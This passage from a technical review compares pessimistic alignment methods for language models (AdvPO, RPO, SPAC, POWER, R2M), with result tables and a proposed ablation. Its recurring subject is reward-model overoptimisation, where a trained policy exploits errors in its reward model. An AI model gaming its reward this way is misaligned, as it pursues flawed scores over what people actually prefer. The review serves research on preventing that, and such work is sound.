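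Zhang and colleagues prove that penalising each response is at least as conservative as penalising the average. Suppose half of a policy's answers are 100 words longer than the reference's and half are 100 words shorter, and an extra 100 words could change the reward by anything from −1 to 1 point. A separate penalty for each answer, measured from the reference, subtracts 1 point from every answer. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the effect of length on the long answers cancels its effect on the short ones. This is sensible if the reward is linear in the embedding. If people dislike both very long and very short answers, the embedding needs a feature that captures this, or AdvPO won't penalise the risk.

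Comparing AdvPO with LWUN-s in the table tests part of this argument, because LWUN-s uses the same uncertainty estimates but applies them to each response. AdvPO clearly beat LWUN-s on TL;DR, but LWUN-s also lacks reference responses. AdvPO-noRef differs from AdvPO only in lacking reference responses, and AdvPO beat it by an even larger margin. Averaging before taking the worst case therefore doesn't seem to have helped much by itself, and the reference responses probably account for most of AdvPO's lead on that dataset.

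The ensembles in the table had a further disadvantage. The first used three 3-billion-parameter models, to match the total size of AdvPO's single 7-billion-parameter reward model. Smaller reward models are usually less accurate, so this comparison reflects both the quality of the reward and how the method handles uncertainty. In the synthetic tests, disagreement within that ensemble didn't rise steadily with the reward model's actual error on TL;DR, and using five models instead of three didn't fix this. LWUN-s beat the ensemble by 64% to 26% on TL;DR, although both penalise each response separately. So the source of the uncertainty estimate can matter a lot, whichever objective the developer uses.

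### RPO against DPO

RPO adds an SFT loss to DPO, and in its theory that loss can be interpreted as relative pessimism. Liu and colleagues tested RPO by substituting it for DPO in the training recipes of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. They report that RPO did consistently better than DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. In MT-Bench, a model grades answers to multi-turn questions, and in AlpacaEval 2.0, a model compares each answer with a fixed opponent's.

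Liu and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred responses during training. Under DPO this can fall a long way, because the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If training lowers the log-probability of a preferred response by 20 and that of the rejected one by 60, then with β = 0.1 the implied reward gap grows by 4 and the loss falls, even though the model has become far less likely to give the preferred response. They found that RPO greatly reduced this decline. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the SFT loss directly trains the model to keep those probabilities high, whatever the reason for adding it.

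RPO's higher scores may also have causes that don't involve an adversary. Training on good answers may help a model stay fluent or keep skills that the comparisons don't exercise. Comparing RPO with DPO also doesn't test relative against absolute pessimism, because DPO's only pessimism is its KL term. A more informative experiment would keep the weight on the SFT loss fixed and change the responses that loss is computed on, for example to the starting model's own. The theory predicts that the choice of responses determines which behaviour is protected from harm.

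A later test by a different group, Nguyen and colleagues, was less favourable. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, with several methods and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The first two columns of numbers show how often each method's answers beat the preferred responses in the Anthropic HH data, according to a reward model and to GPT-4. IS-DPO is their own importance-sampling method, χ-PO adds a χ² penalty, and Length-DPO penalises long answers.

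| Method | HH win rate, reward model (%) | HH win rate, GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| χ-PO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| Length-DPO | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

RPO scored below DPO on all four measures. Three of the gaps are small, but the 4.6-point gap under GPT-4 is many times the half-point or so of variation between seeds. The result shows that the advantage Liu and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model and dataset. It doesn't refute RPO, since another SFT weight or a larger model might change the order.

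The table also includes a rare comparison between a trained policy and its reference. Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses as RPO's baseline in their experiments, and here RPO beat such responses about two times in three under GPT-4 evaluation. DPO beat them by a wider margin without a reference term.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient on TL;DR, with a gold reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, RPO still overoptimised. Like most of the other earlier methods, it did best after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO and χ-PO maintained their performance. RPO's decline may partly reflect a weaker reference term. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the SFT loss has a weight of β/λ, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 at a fixed λ also cuts that weight to a tenth. Varying λ at a fixed β would better test how much protection the reference gives.

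### SPAC and POWER

Ji and colleagues tested SPAC on a version of Mistral-7B, using 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the preferences. They used a different 20,000 comparisons in each of three rounds. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover areas such as science and common sense, and the score on one of them, the mathematics benchmark GSM8k.

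| Model | Average | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 62.68 / 62.34 / 60.57 | 38.97 / 41.24 / 34.87 |
| SPAC, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 63.05 / 64.35 / 64.47 | 38.67 / 41.55 / 40.86 |

This experiment is a rough test of the data-fit weight λ, because SPIN is SPAC's extreme case at λ = 0 and DPO is its extreme case at unlimited λ. SPAC used λ = 1 and did better than both on average. SPIN improved at first and then lost nearly all of its gain. These results fit the theory, in which some pessimism helps but too much leaves only imitation. However, the experiment covers only three values of λ, and the methods differ in other ways. For example, DPO learned only from the recorded responses, while SPAC and SPIN also trained on fresh responses from the model itself. SPIN was already ahead of DPO after its first round, which used only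 a third of the prompts, so fresh responses may explain some of SPAC's lead.

The benchmarks are also a poor measure of what SPAC is designed to maximise, because they test knowledge and reasoning rather than the reward behind the preferences. About half of SPAC's total gain over the starting model came from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 43.0 to 55.8. On GSM8k, SPAC was slightly worse than the starting model after the first round and slightly better after the third. Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism reduces forgetting. This is plausible, but they used one random seed, and none of the methods they compared uses absolute pessimism.

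POWER's results are harder to interpret because the tested algorithm, POWER-DL, also uses dynamic labels, which change the recorded preferences during training so that untrustworthy comparisons have less influence. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), POWER-DL beat DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no anchor model, on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a model as judge. The advantage held across dataset sizes and across different gaps between the starting model and the data. Performance on mathematics and truthfulness stayed the same or improved. DPO and SimPO lack the baseline, the entropy bonus and the dynamic labels, so we can't tell from their lower scores which of the three helped.

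### How much do the judges matter?

Nguyen and colleagues found that Length-DPO ranked second of five according to the reward model but last according to GPT-4, even though both scored answers from the same training runs. Whether penalising length appears to help or hurt therefore depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdict sometimes reversed when they swapped the order of two answers, so they brought in human annotators.

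Length may affect newer results too. Huang and colleagues report that their method, R2M, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary RLOO, but by only 2.9 to 6.1 points after a correction for length. To address overoptimisation, R2M updates the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activations, instead of penalising uncertainty. Its updates treat the responses that the reward model already scores highest and lowest as new comparisons, so they add no human evidence about which responses are better. Still, pessimistic methods now need to outperform alternatives like R2M, and the 2024 experiments compare mainly with plain PPO and DPO.

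Those experiments also used small models by current standards. The policies trained with RPO, SPAC and AdvPO had about 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues call for tests at around 70 billion. A larger reward model may make fewer errors for pessimism to guard against, while a stronger policy may be better at finding the errors that remain. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

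### An experiment that would separate the objectives

A few changes could make the AdvPO ablation a proper test. Researchers would train four versions from the same starting model, one for each combination of including or omitting the uncertainty set and the reference term. All four would use RLOO, so that each has the same protection against noise from the prompts. A fifth version would omit the uncertainty set but add an SFT loss on the reference responses, to measure how much imitation alone contributes. A gold reward model would serve as the true reward, and the reference responses would come from the starting model, which every version can reproduce.

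Experiments should vary the radius by a factor of about a thousand, use several seeds at each value, and report mainly the policy's true reward minus the reference's. In theory, as the radius grows, the true reward under relative pessimism falls back to the reference's level and stays there, while under absolute pessimism it eventually drops below that level. If both curves level off at the reference, subtracting the reference's reward in the training objective matters less in practice than the theory suggests.

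A second check would add a different constant to each reward function in the uncertainty set, for every prompt. Relative pessimism should still produce the same policy, apart from random variation, but absolute pessimism may not. If the absolute version's policy barely changes even when the constants are large, the missing zero point is a smaller problem for language models than the theory suggests.

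The test would also need more prompts if human or model judges replaced the gold reward. Reliably telling a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 800 comparisons without ties, several times as many as the AdvPO ablation used on either dataset.
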